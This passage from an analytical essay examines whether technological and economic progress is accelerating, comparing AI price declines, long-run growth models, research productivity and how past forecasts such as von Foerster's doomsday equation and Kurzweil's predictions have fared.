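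The adoption time of an older invention also depends on which date is counted as its start. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers had made about 130,000 calculating machines by 1910. That was 268 years after Blaise Pascal built the first surviving one, 90 years after the patent for the first machine with large sales, and 25 years after William Burroughs invented his adding machine. Dating old technologies from their first prototype and new ones from their first successful product makes adoption times appear to have fallen sharply.

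A chart of successful inventions also leaves out recent ones that are spreading slowly. A chart made in 2005 could include an invention from 1991 only if it had reached a quarter of Americans within 14 years, while an invention from 1876 could have taken over a century. Even if adoption times had never changed, the chart would slope downward near its end. To avoid this, we would have to follow every promising invention from its start, including those that never spread.

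In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn followed 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies sooner. Their study is better evidence of faster spread than Kurzweil's chart because it covers many countries and applies one statistical model to all of them, but it still includes only technologies that succeeded.

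While the delay between invention and use is shrinking, new technologies reach people faster than inventors produce them. If a delay of 45 years shrinks by four years per decade, technologies arrive at a steady 1.7 times the rate of invention. After about 110 years the delay is gone, and the rate of arrival drops back to the rate of invention.

Companies can also adopt a technology without getting much out of it. By 2020, 14 years after Amazon opened its cloud computing service to the public, 53 percent of British businesses bought some cloud services. Yet Coyle and Hampton cite evidence that only a minority of companies have used digital technology to become more productive. They conclude that companies now need better skills and organisation more than cheaper computing.

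### The falling price of AI

The steepest curve so far comes from AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by the group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

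Roodman and Bye say that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These are ratios of logarithmic growth rates, so "six times faster" means that the price takes a sixth as long to halve. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) gives most of the periods. Together they imply:

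| Technology | Period | Price divided each year by | Price halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | mostly since 2023 | 13 | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | over two decades | 1.9 | 13 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.5 | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.15 | 5 years |
| Electricity | the century to 1973 | 1.05 | 15 years |

The comparison covers a few years of AI but decades of the other technologies, and a short period may happen to be when a technology improves fastest. In Nordhaus's data, the price of computing halved every 11 months between the 1980s and the 1990s. Compared with computing in that period, AI is about 3.5 times faster rather than six times faster.

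Roodman and Bye found that the price also falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, compared with 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Part of the early fall may therefore come from shrinking profit margins instead of better technology. A reader, Nils Lehr, commented that investors' money also lets AI companies sell below cost, which would make the price curve steeper than better technology alone would.

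Other estimates vary widely. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a factor of 5 to 10 a year and attributed the fall to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Even a fivefold fall each year is faster than the fall in the price of computing in any period of Nordhaus's table.

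AI is thus an example of a new technology improving faster than earlier ones did. This does not show that technology in general has sped up, because Roodman and Bye compared AI with four technologies that they chose, and even among those, batteries improved more slowly after 1991 than computing had since 1940.

The price of reaching a fixed test score is also only part of the cost of getting work done. Another reader pointed out that people who use AI pay for failed attempts and for checking the results. If an answer costs 30 cents and checking it costs a dollar, making the answer free lowers the total by less than a quarter.

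## Economic growth, population and research effort

Economists can compare chips, batteries and lamps on one scale because nearly everything people use has a price. Output rises when a new technique lets people make more with the same work, or make something that buyers value more. The inflation-adjusted value of everything a country or the world produces in a year is therefore the broadest available proxy for technology.

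Output also rises when people work longer hours or build more factories, without any new technology. Total factor productivity, which Kelly and colleagues compared with their patent index, removes these contributions. If owners of capital receive a third of all income, the sum is:

productivity growth = output growth − 1/3 × capital growth − 2/3 × labour growth

If output and capital both grow by 3 percent a year and labour by 1 percent, productivity grows by about 1.3 percent. As the blog post *Is growth linear, not exponential?* points out, nobody measures this number directly. The number includes whatever the labour and capital figures leave out, such as better management, new regulations and errors.

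Output figures also miss many improvements in goods. Nordhaus argued in 1997 that standard measures grossly understate growth for this reason, and the economist Brad De Long responded by adding an extra fourfold rise to his estimates of world output between 1800 and 2000. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, left this correction out because goods had also improved before 1800 and he couldn't tell by how much.

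The correction adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. Applied to US income per head, it would shorten the doubling time from 41 years to 29. The doubling time would fall to Kurzweil's ten years only if statisticians had missed a 190-fold improvement in every century.

### The long record

Growth has sped up enormously over the very long run. According to the figures in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), world population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from the year 1 to 1600. These rates correspond to doubling times of about 95,000, 1,900 and 950 years. Income per person probably changed little over most of this time, so total output grew about as slowly as population. By contrast, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019.

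In the richest and most technologically advanced countries, by contrast, growth in income per head has been constant for 150 years, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021). US income per head has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, and by close to 2 percent since the late nineteenth century. Electric power, antibiotics, computers and the Internet all arrived during those 150 years without a lasting change in the pace of growth.

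Income per head that grows 2 percent a year doubles every 35 years and rises about sevenfold in a century. The yearly gain also rises sevenfold, far less than Kurzweil's factor of 1,024. Total world output grew faster because population grew too. It rose about 36-fold over the twentieth century on the figures Huebner used, doubling every 19 years.

### Constant percentages or constant steps

Productivity has grown less steadily than income. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon estimates the growth of total factor productivity in the United States:

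| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.9% | 37 years |
| 1970–1994 | 0.6% | about 120 years |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0% | about 70 years |
| 2004–2014 | 0.4% | about 170 years |

Growth was also much slower before 1920, so it peaked in the middle of the twentieth century. Gordon attributes this peak to electricity, the internal combustion engine and other inventions of the late nineteenth century, which took decades to spread. In his view, computers and the Internet produced only the brief revival in growth after 1994.

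A falling percentage doesn't have to mean that people are inventing less. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argued that economists had been fitting the wrong curve to productivity. If A is its level, the two candidates are:

- exponential: log A(t + τ) = log A(t) + gτ + noise
- additive: A(t + τ) = A(t) + bτ + noise

Here g is a roughly constant yearly percentage and b is a roughly constant yearly amount. Philippon found that the additive equation worked better across countries and periods, and that US productivity had followed a straight line for 90 years. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) retested the US data with a method that gave the additive equation low initial odds, and the data still favoured it.

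Suppose productivity stood at 100 in 1930 and has risen by 2.5 points every year since. It reaches 200 in 1970 and 325 in 2020. The growth rate falls from 2.5 percent in 1930 to 1.25 percent in 1970 and 0.8 percent in 2020, although the yearly improvement stays the same. An exponential curve with the same start and end would reach 180 in 1975, while the straight line reaches about 212. That gap is visible in ninety years of data. If the exponential curve were instead drawn through the start and end of only the last twenty years, it would never differ from the line by more than about 0.3 percent, so nobody could tell them apart.

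Constant steps explain only part of the slowdown that Gordon reports. In the example, average growth falls from 1.7 percent a year in 1930–1970 to 1.0 percent in 1970–2014, while in Gordon's figures it falls from 1.9 percent to an average of 0.6 percent. By Gordon's figures, the yearly steps themselves became about 40 percent smaller after 1970, whereas Philippon finds that they stayed the same size. A ten-year doubling requires yearly additions to rise 5.7-fold between 2000 and 2025, and neither result comes close to that. Even steady growth of 2 percent a year gives only a 1.6-fold rise.

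Philippon does find acceleration over longer periods, but it came in jumps. The yearly steps grew larger in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, and stayed roughly constant in between. The second gap between these dates is shorter than the first, but two gaps are too few to establish that the jumps are coming faster. If the next gap had shrunk in the same proportion, the steps would have grown again in the 1980s, and Philippon found no such change in the United States.

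Even if productivity rises by the same amount each decade, living standards can rise by increasing amounts, because richer societies also accumulate more capital. With the one-third capital share used above, and capital growing in line with output, output per worker is proportional to productivity raised to the power 1.5. When productivity rises from 100 to 200 and then to 300, output per worker rises from 100 to 283 and then to 520, a gain of 183 followed by a gain of 237. The percentage growth rate of output per worker still falls toward zero in the long run.

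### More people, more ideas

Kremer explains the much older acceleration by the same feedback between population and invention that Korotayev describes. His basic model needs only population p, technology A and a fixed amount of land:

1. Output is A × p^α, where α is less than 1 because extra farmers on the same land each produce less. Income per head is therefore A × p^(α−1).
2. If income rises above the level at which population is stable, people have more surviving children until income falls back to it. With income fixed in this way, the growth rate of A must equal (1 − α) times the growth rate of p.
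3. Each person is equally likely to invent something, and everyone can use the result. The growth rate of A is therefore g × p, where g is a constant.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, the growth rate of p is [g / (1 − α)] × p.

The growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so doubling the number of people doubles the growth rate. This is hyperbolic growth, the same form as von Foerster's population curve. The third step relies on ideas being shareable. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but any number can use its design, and inventing the design takes the same effort however many use it. De Vries's constant rate of milestones per billion people rests on the same reasoning.

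Kremer also considered the case where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate of population p is then proportional to p^α, or roughly p^(2/3), so population still grows hyperbolically. Philippon's straight lines are therefore compatible with accelerating growth in the past, as long as the number of inventors was growing quickly.

To test the model, Kremer compared population with its growth rate at 37 dates over the last million years. He found that each additional billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points of extra growth per year. The last column below applies that slope. The figures are his except in the last row, where Roodman supplies the growth rate:

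| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth expected from population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 2020 | 7,800 | 1.0% | 4.1% |

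The match is good from about 1000 to 1960 and loose before that. Population accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates when every date counts equally, but only 62 percent when Kremer gives longer periods more weight. The fast growth of the twentieth century therefore contributes a good deal to the close fit.

By 2020, population growth was a quarter of what the slope implies. Kremer had expected a slowdown, because the second step of the model, in which more output produces more people, can't hold forever. Families can have only so many children, so when technology improves fast enough, output grows faster than population and income per head rises. At high incomes, parents tend to have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on each child's education. More output then stops producing more people, even without famine or shortage,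 and the feedback ends.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas came next, with cities and farming, and had 0.36 people per square kilometre. Australia followed, with a population of hunter-gatherers and a density of 0.026. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out.

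Four inhabited regions would fall into this order at random 1 time in 24, so the evidence is only suggestive. Larger regions also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not be the whole reason. Kremer's model gets the order right but not the population densities. When he set it to match the Old World, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of his estimate. The match also required an effect of population on growth about six times as strong as the one in his historical data.

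### One curve or a series of growth modes

Roodman applied a similar equation to world output instead of population:

growth rate = s × (output)^B + δ + random shocks

The constant B sets how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy, while δ allows for gradual losses, such as forgotten knowledge. The random shocks let the equation describe many possible histories, including ones in which an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so the growth rate rises by nearly half each time output doubles. Most of the historical data points fall close to the middle of the range the equation gives.

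The equation also sends output to infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman doesn't expect this to happen. He takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it might speed up greatly or collapse. In one simulation he added a stock of natural resources that production uses up, and output fell to zero instead of rising to infinity.

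Growth since 1960 has fallen further and further behind his curve. Without the shocks and losses, a curve that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but world output had grown by an average of about 3.7 percent a year since 2000. In the data for 1820, 1870 and 1913, output grew faster than the curve predicted. These long runs of errors in the same direction suggest that history has distinct phases that a single smooth curve leaves out.

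Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, built his model from such phases. He assumed that growth has a constant rate within each mode, and that a faster mode occasionally takes over. In a revision from May 2000, his preferred version has three:

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
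| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

This model's average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the comparison favours the growth-mode model, because Hanson could adjust eight numbers to fit it to the data and only about three to fit a hyperbola.

In this model, farming gives way to industry so gradually that industry becomes the larger part only in 2020. World output in the model is then growing by about 5.5 percent a year and still accelerating. Actual growth over the previous two decades was a third lower, so Hanson's industrial mode also looks too fast.

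Hanson then estimated that the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in a further growth mode, if that mode were faster than industry by the same factor as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors. In another version, he gave the doubling time in days and called the evidence for it weak. He had only three jumps between modes to extrapolate from, including one from the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, to the growth of hunting populations.

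The steady growth of the last 150 years is an anomaly on Roodman's curve, and it gets larger every decade. In Hanson's account, such growth is typical of a mature growth mode and gives no indication of when the next mode might start. Both models allow for much faster growth in the future, but neither identifies what would cause it.

### Doubts about the ancient data

Figures for the world economy in 5000 BC are estimates, because nobody kept accounts. Roodman takes his margins of error for population estimates from a climate research database. They are 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. Estimates by different authors rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but mainly because the authors copied or adjusted one another's figures. De Long similarly warned, in notes hosted by Equitable Growth, that agreement between estimates doesn't make them correct.

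Even two of the newer figures are doubtful. For about 750,000 BC, Hanson replaced an old guess with a 1984 estimate of half a million people. Roodman checked the calculation and found that the area and population density used in that estimate imply 9.65 million.

Ancient output figures are weaker still, because economists derive most of them from population. De Long estimated early incomes from how fast population was growing. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a year in 10,000 BC and used population to fill the gaps between later estimates. His series therefore shows income per head falling during the Black Death, although historians think survivors in Europe became richer. For most of history, the curve for world output mainly reflects population estimates, so it isn't independent evidence that technology accelerated.

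The errors have little effect on Roodman's end date. Lowering all the early figures, the oldest by more than half, moves it from 2047 to 2050, and raising them in the same way moves it to 2043. The errors matter more for deciding whether growth followed one curve or several modes. When Roodman extended his data back to a million BC, one of 99 simulated histories starting from that date took off, and the other 98 ended in decline. The equation could hardly account for both a million years of near-stagnation and the rapid growth that followed.

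The evidence that growth accelerated is much stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the acceleration. The growth rate between 10,000 BC and the year 1 was about 50 times the rate before 10,000 BC, and no plausible error in the estimates would remove a difference that large.

### More researchers for the same growth

Population growth alone can't explain why American incomes kept growing at the same pace, because US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. But the number of people doing research grew much faster than the population.

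Many economists treat growth as the product of two numbers:

growth rate of output = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must be falling. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found this pattern almost everywhere they looked, including in individual companies. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as it did in the early 1970s. Its steady pace is therefore partly the result of hiring more researchers.

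NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017) reports that the researchers found similar declines in medicine and in research on crop yields. In a passage that MIT Sloan quotes, they calculated that research effort across the whole US economy must double every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

As an example, take a country that starts with 1,000 researchers. Their number grows by 4 percent a year, while output grows by a steady 2 percent:

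| Year | Researchers | Output growth | Percentage points of growth per 1,000 researchers | Output added per researcher (year 0 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2% | 2.00 | 100 |
| 25 | 2,666 | 2% | 0.75 | 62 |
| 50 | 7,107 | 2% | 0.28 | 38 |
| 100 | 50,505 | 2% | 0.04 | 14 |

The fourth column shows research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it, the percentage growth in output per researcher, which halves every 18 years. The last column shows the amount of output each researcher adds, which halves only every 36 years. About half of the measured decline therefore comes from expecting each researcher to raise an ever larger total by the same percentage. That is a demanding standard if new ideas add to old ones instead of multiplying them, as Philippon believes. But each researcher adds less on either measure, so extra research effort is keeping growth steady in this country.

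### Harder to find, or harder to turn into growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth will look like a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first released in 2025), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues measured ideas separately from growth, using patents to represent them. They then looked at how research spending led to patents and how patents led to growth. Their data cover every private company with employees in the United States from 1977 to 2021.

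In these data, too, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But the number of patents per dollar of research rose. Within a typical company, 10 percent more research spending went with 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8 percent more by the 2010s. Returns still diminish, since patents rise by a smaller percentage than spending, but they diminish less than they used to.

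Earlier studies had found fewer patents per research dollar, and so did Fort and colleagues when they looked only at publicly listed companies. Invention has since moved to companies that such samples often miss. Fort and colleagues used Kelly and colleagues' text method to identify breakthrough patents and found that manufacturers' share of them fell from 73 to 12 percent.

Patents are an uncertain measure of ideas, for the same reasons that Huebner's patent series was hard to interpret. Companies may have started to patent smaller inventions. Fort and colleagues reply that, if so, the link between an increase in a company's patents and its growth should have weakened over time, but it was strongest in the later years. This is a good answer for ideas that companies patent. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that it can't settle the question for other ideas, which may matter more for growth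 and may be getting harder to find.

The study did find a decline in growth unrelated to a company's own patents, especially after 2002. This may be because companies now benefit less from each other's ideas. Economists have also proposed regulation and weaker competition as causes, but the study doesn't establish which is responsible. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas might just be "harder to sell".

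Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on patents. Between 1976 and 2018, the productivity gain that American manufacturing companies got from an extra dollar of research increased. National productivity could still stagnate if companies gain partly at their competitors' expense.

Fort and colleagues' data confirm that the United States gets less growth for each dollar of research than it did in the 1970s. The dispute is over whether ideas are getting harder to find or the country is getting worse at turning them into growth. In the first case, only more research can keep growth steady, while in the second, the right reforms could raise growth without more researchers.

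### What happens when the inputs slow down

Growth in the number of people developing technology can explain why economic growth accelerated for most of history and then became fairly steady. At first, better technology led to a larger population and therefore more inventors, who improved technology faster. After births stopped rising with income, the number of researchers kept growing at a fairly steady rate, and so did output. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* makes this argument, and adds that models in which ideas get harder to find therefore give no reason to expect growth to have sped up since 1880.

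The example of the country with 1,000 researchers shows what this implies for the future. Its researchers grow twice as fast as its output, and a common way to write such a relationship is:

growth rate of output = c × researchers / (output)²

where c is a constant. If the number of researchers stops growing, output continues to rise, but each increase makes the next one harder. Growth falls from 2 percent to 1 percent after 25 years and to 0.4 percent after a century. Output is then 2.2 times its starting level, whereas another century of 2 percent growth would have raised it about sevenfold. If the number of researchers grows by 2 percent a year instead of 4, growth eventually settles at 1 percent.

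For growth to accelerate until output doubled every ten years, the number of researchers would have to double every five years, a millionfold increase over a century. This assumes that the number of researchers must grow twice as fast as output. The ratio is probably higher for the real US economy, since Roodman reports that Bloom and colleagues put it at 3.1. It may be lower if Fort and colleagues are right that part of the apparent difficulty of finding ideas comes from obstacles a country could remove.

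Population growth won't supply that many researchers, since even the United Nations' high projection has it slowing to 0.7 percent a year by 2100. The share of people doing research could rise, but only so far. If one person in a hundred does research today, making everyone a researcher would provide fewer than seven doublings, enough for about 33 years. After that, the number of researchers could keep doubling only if something other than people, such as AI, did the research.

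## How forecasts drawn from these trends have fared

Several forecasts based on these trends were for dates that have now arrived. According to an equation from 1960, the world's population would become infinite in November 2026. Kurzweil's century of progress was due around the start of 2026. Huebner's curve gave levels for 2018 and 2024. Modis expected a milestone around 2033 that he now dates to 2023.

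### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people may be different because they can communicate. If they cooperate closely enough, humanity acts like a single player in a game against nature, and more people make it a stronger player. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the resulting equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

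population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent. The year 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke and points out that the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

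This table compares the formula with the population figures used in earlier sections:

| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Growth per year, formula | Growth per year, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
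| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% | 1.0% |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | infinite | 0.8% |

The actual population stayed ahead of the formula for over thirty years. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article in Science, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But according to Our World in Data, the growth rate had peaked at 2.3 percent in 1963, when the formula required only about 1.6 percent. This faster growth gave the population a lead that lasted until the 1990s, even as growth slowed.

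The equation's failure was visible in growth rates by 1980, well before it was visible in the size of the population. This may be why Korotayev dates the break to the early 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives 8.30 billion for 1 July, based on United Nations projections, and annual growth of 0.83 percent, which implies about 8.33 billion by 13 November. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for July. The formula gives 179 billion people for one year before the November date.

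Von Foerster and colleagues did not expect an infinite population. Their article's subtitle says this would happen only if growth continued as it had for two thousand years, and Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't really believe it would happen. They wanted societies to control their numbers with a "peoplo-stat", and calculated that this would require roughly halving the birth rate. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the article as tongue-in-cheek and thinks von Foerster expected some such limit to emerge.

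The birth rate did fall by about half (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Cohen explains that people chose to have fewer children, which the equation didn't allow for. Death rates have fallen too, so the population is still growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Von Foerster and colleagues did get one unconditional forecast right. When many people feared mass famine, they expected technology to keep feeding a growing population for at least three more generations. Two generations later, DeGeurin (2026) wrote in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that they had been right that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed.

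### A century of progress in 25 years

In January 2001, Kurzweil wrote that the world would make a century of progress, at the rate of that time, in only 25 calendar years. But if the rate of progress doubles smoothly every ten years, 25 years bring only about 67 years' worth:

(10 / ln 2) × (2^2.5 − 1) ≈ 67

The fairer test of his theory is therefore whether the world made 67 years of progress by the start of 2026.

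Kurzweil did tie the forecast to one observable outcome. A Nobel laureate on a panel had said that self-replicating molecular-scale machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that this was a reasonable estimate at the current rate of progress, but expected progress to speed up enough to reach them in 25. Nobody has built such machines. This counts against him, but not decisively, because the hundred years was itself a guess and the machines may be much harder to build than either man thought.

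For anything measured in numbers, we can divide the total gain since 2000 by the yearly gain at the start of that period. The calculations below use figures from earlier sections. For productivity and world output, the starting yearly gain is an average over the surrounding years.

| Measure | Calendar years | Years of progress expected from ten-year doubling | Years of progress made |
|---|---|---|---|
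| US total factor productivity, 2000–2014 | 14 | 24 | 8 |
| World output, 2000–2019 | 19 | 39 | 27 |
| Computing per dollar on CPUs, 2000–2022, by amount added | 22 | 52 | about 167 |
| Computing per dollar on CPUs, 2000–2022, by number of doublings | 22 | 52 | about 10 |

The economic measures fall well short of a century's worth of progress by 2025. Gordon's productivity figures stop in 2014, and American productivity would have had to rise by another 85 percent in the following eleven years to reach that level. The actual rise was far smaller. If Philippon is right that productivity rises by the same amount each year, the 25 years to 2025 brought only 25 years' worth of progress.

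The last two rows use the same data, Coyle and Hampton's estimates for ordinary processors. The computing power that a dollar buys rose about 95-fold in 22 years. Around 2000 it was rising by about 56 percent a year. If we count the amount added, progress easily beat the forecast, because Kurzweil's century of progress had arrived by about 2014. If we count doublings, progress slowed to less than half its earlier speed, because the roughly 6.6 doublings took 22 years and would have taken only ten at the pace of 2000.

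Kurzweil used both ways of counting. His "years of progress" add up amounts, while his model of computing depends on a rising growth rate. The comparison with graphics processors showed that his formula for the price of computing was far too optimistic. His forecast that Moore's Law would end by 2019 was closer. Ordinary processors almost stopped getting cheaper in the mid-2010s, and graphics processors took over part of the work, much as he thought a new kind of hardware would.

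Kurzweil did best on AI. As Modis notes, his 2005 book forecast its arrival by 2029. In 2001 no program could hold a useful conversation about an unfamiliar scientific problem. By January 2025, a model could correctly answer three-quarters of the questions on a test of PhD-level science, and AI systems now write software and do research that used to require trained specialists. At its 2000 pace, AI research might well have taken more than a century to get this far, although no one has a unit of AI progress that would settle the question.

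AI arrived about when he said it would, even though computing got cheaper much more slowly than he had forecast. Companies made up the difference by spending far more on chips and finding better algorithms, so getting the date for AI right doesn't confirm his curve for the price of computing. Their response does fit another part of his argument, that a technology attracts more resources as it becomes more useful.

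The general claim can't be scored, because Kurzweil never defined a year of progress. AI improved enormously, world output grew at a fairly ordinary pace, and American productivity grew slowly. Depending on how much weight we give each one, the total could be anywhere from about 10 to well over 100 years of progress.

### Huebner's dates

Huebner calculated that the rate of innovation would fall below three events per year per billion people in 2024, lower than the highest rate of the Dark Ages. He also expected technology to reach 90 percent of its economic limit by 2018. He said he meant to show how rapidly the rate of innovation was declining, not to predict exactly when it would reach a given level.

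His list of events can't test either prediction because it stops in 2003. An updated list would need editors who applied the same standards to the new entries, and they would still have to wait decades to learn which events of 2024 mattered. Nobody can observe the limit of technology, so the "90 percent" in the second prediction comes entirely from the fitted curve, which reaches that level in 2018 whatever people invent in the meantime.

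Even a good list might not settle the matter soon. Given actual population growth, Huebner's equation gives about 23 events in 2024, the same as in 1873, and about 580 between 2004 and 2024. If the world had kept up its pace from the year 2000, it would have produced about 720. Editors could easily create or hide a gap that size by being a little stricter or more lenient. A count several times higher than 580 would be much harder to attribute to editors' choices.

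Other series suggest that Huebner was too pessimistic, at least about the total. American patents per resident have risen above their old peak, and Kelly and colleagues' index of breakthrough patents was still high when their data ended in 2010. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant. That would mean a decline per person as the population grew, as Huebner expected, but his curve implies that the total was also falling before 2010.

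These series don't count the same things as his list, so they are only indirect evidence. The fall in growth per researcher fits his view that invention has become harder, but it doesn't show that invention has a limit.

Huebner also suggested that if the limit on innovation lay in the human brain rather than the economy, inventions such as AI and tools that filter information might reverse the decline. If AI does raise the rate of innovation, his forecast will have been wrong for a reason he had considered.

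### A milestone ten years early

Modis had forecast the next milestone for around 2033 and, in 2022, named AI as one candidate. He now says AI arrived in 2023 and expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. He finds it encouraging that his new results largely agree with his old ones.

He deserves some credit for naming AI in advance. But his S-curve predicted it for 2033, 38 years after the previous milestone on his list, in 1995. The exponential curve that he rejected predicted 2009. If AI arrived in 2023, the S-curve was ten years too late and the exponential was 14 years too early, and that difference is hardly enough to choose between them.

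The result also depends on when we say AI arrived. Modis dates a milestone from when society begins to feel its effects, a reasonable rule but one that leaves room for judgement. If he had chosen 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the exponential forecast would have been off by three years and the S-curve forecast by 21.

His new forecast has the same weakness. He suggests that the next milestone could combine advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. With so many fields to choose from, he will probably be able to find something important around 2050. A stricter test would be to check whether anything as important as AI appears before about 2040, since on his curve the gaps should now be getting longer. But he would need to specify beforehand how to recognize such a milestone, and when to count it separately rather than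 merge it with AI.

### Why the close fits were misleading

Von Foerster and colleagues knew that people would doubt such a long extrapolation, so they imagined earlier rulers using the equation. With the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Von Foerster's team thought they could predict it to within about ten years, since they were extending the data by only 4 percent.

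The shrinking errors are less impressive than they look, because the forecasts got closer in years mostly as the predicted date got nearer. Charlemagne lived about 1,200 years before that date, so his error was a quarter of the time remaining. Elizabeth's was also about a quarter, and von Foerster and colleagues' was about 15 percent. The 4 percent is misleading too, because on their curve population had grown about 28-fold between the time of Christ and 1958 and would have to grow another tenfold by 2020.

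The problem remained even with better data. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that von Foerster's kind of hyperbola fits only the years from about 1700 to 2000, and that the fitted curve reaches infinity in 2030. He also notes that two earlier researchers, using data up to 2000, got acceptable fits with end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 by changing the exponent slightly.

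Yakovenko then used a curve that peaks instead of going to infinity. It closely fits the population from 1700 to 2023, and predicts a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. By the United Nations' figures, the population had already reached that maximum in 2025. The World Bank figures he used are slightly lower, at 8.06 billion in 2023, but at recent growth rates they would also have passed 8.23 billion by 2026. The predicted fall is steep because his formula makes the decline after 2030 a mirror image of the rise before it. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (Foxen, 2024, *Growing or shrinking?*).

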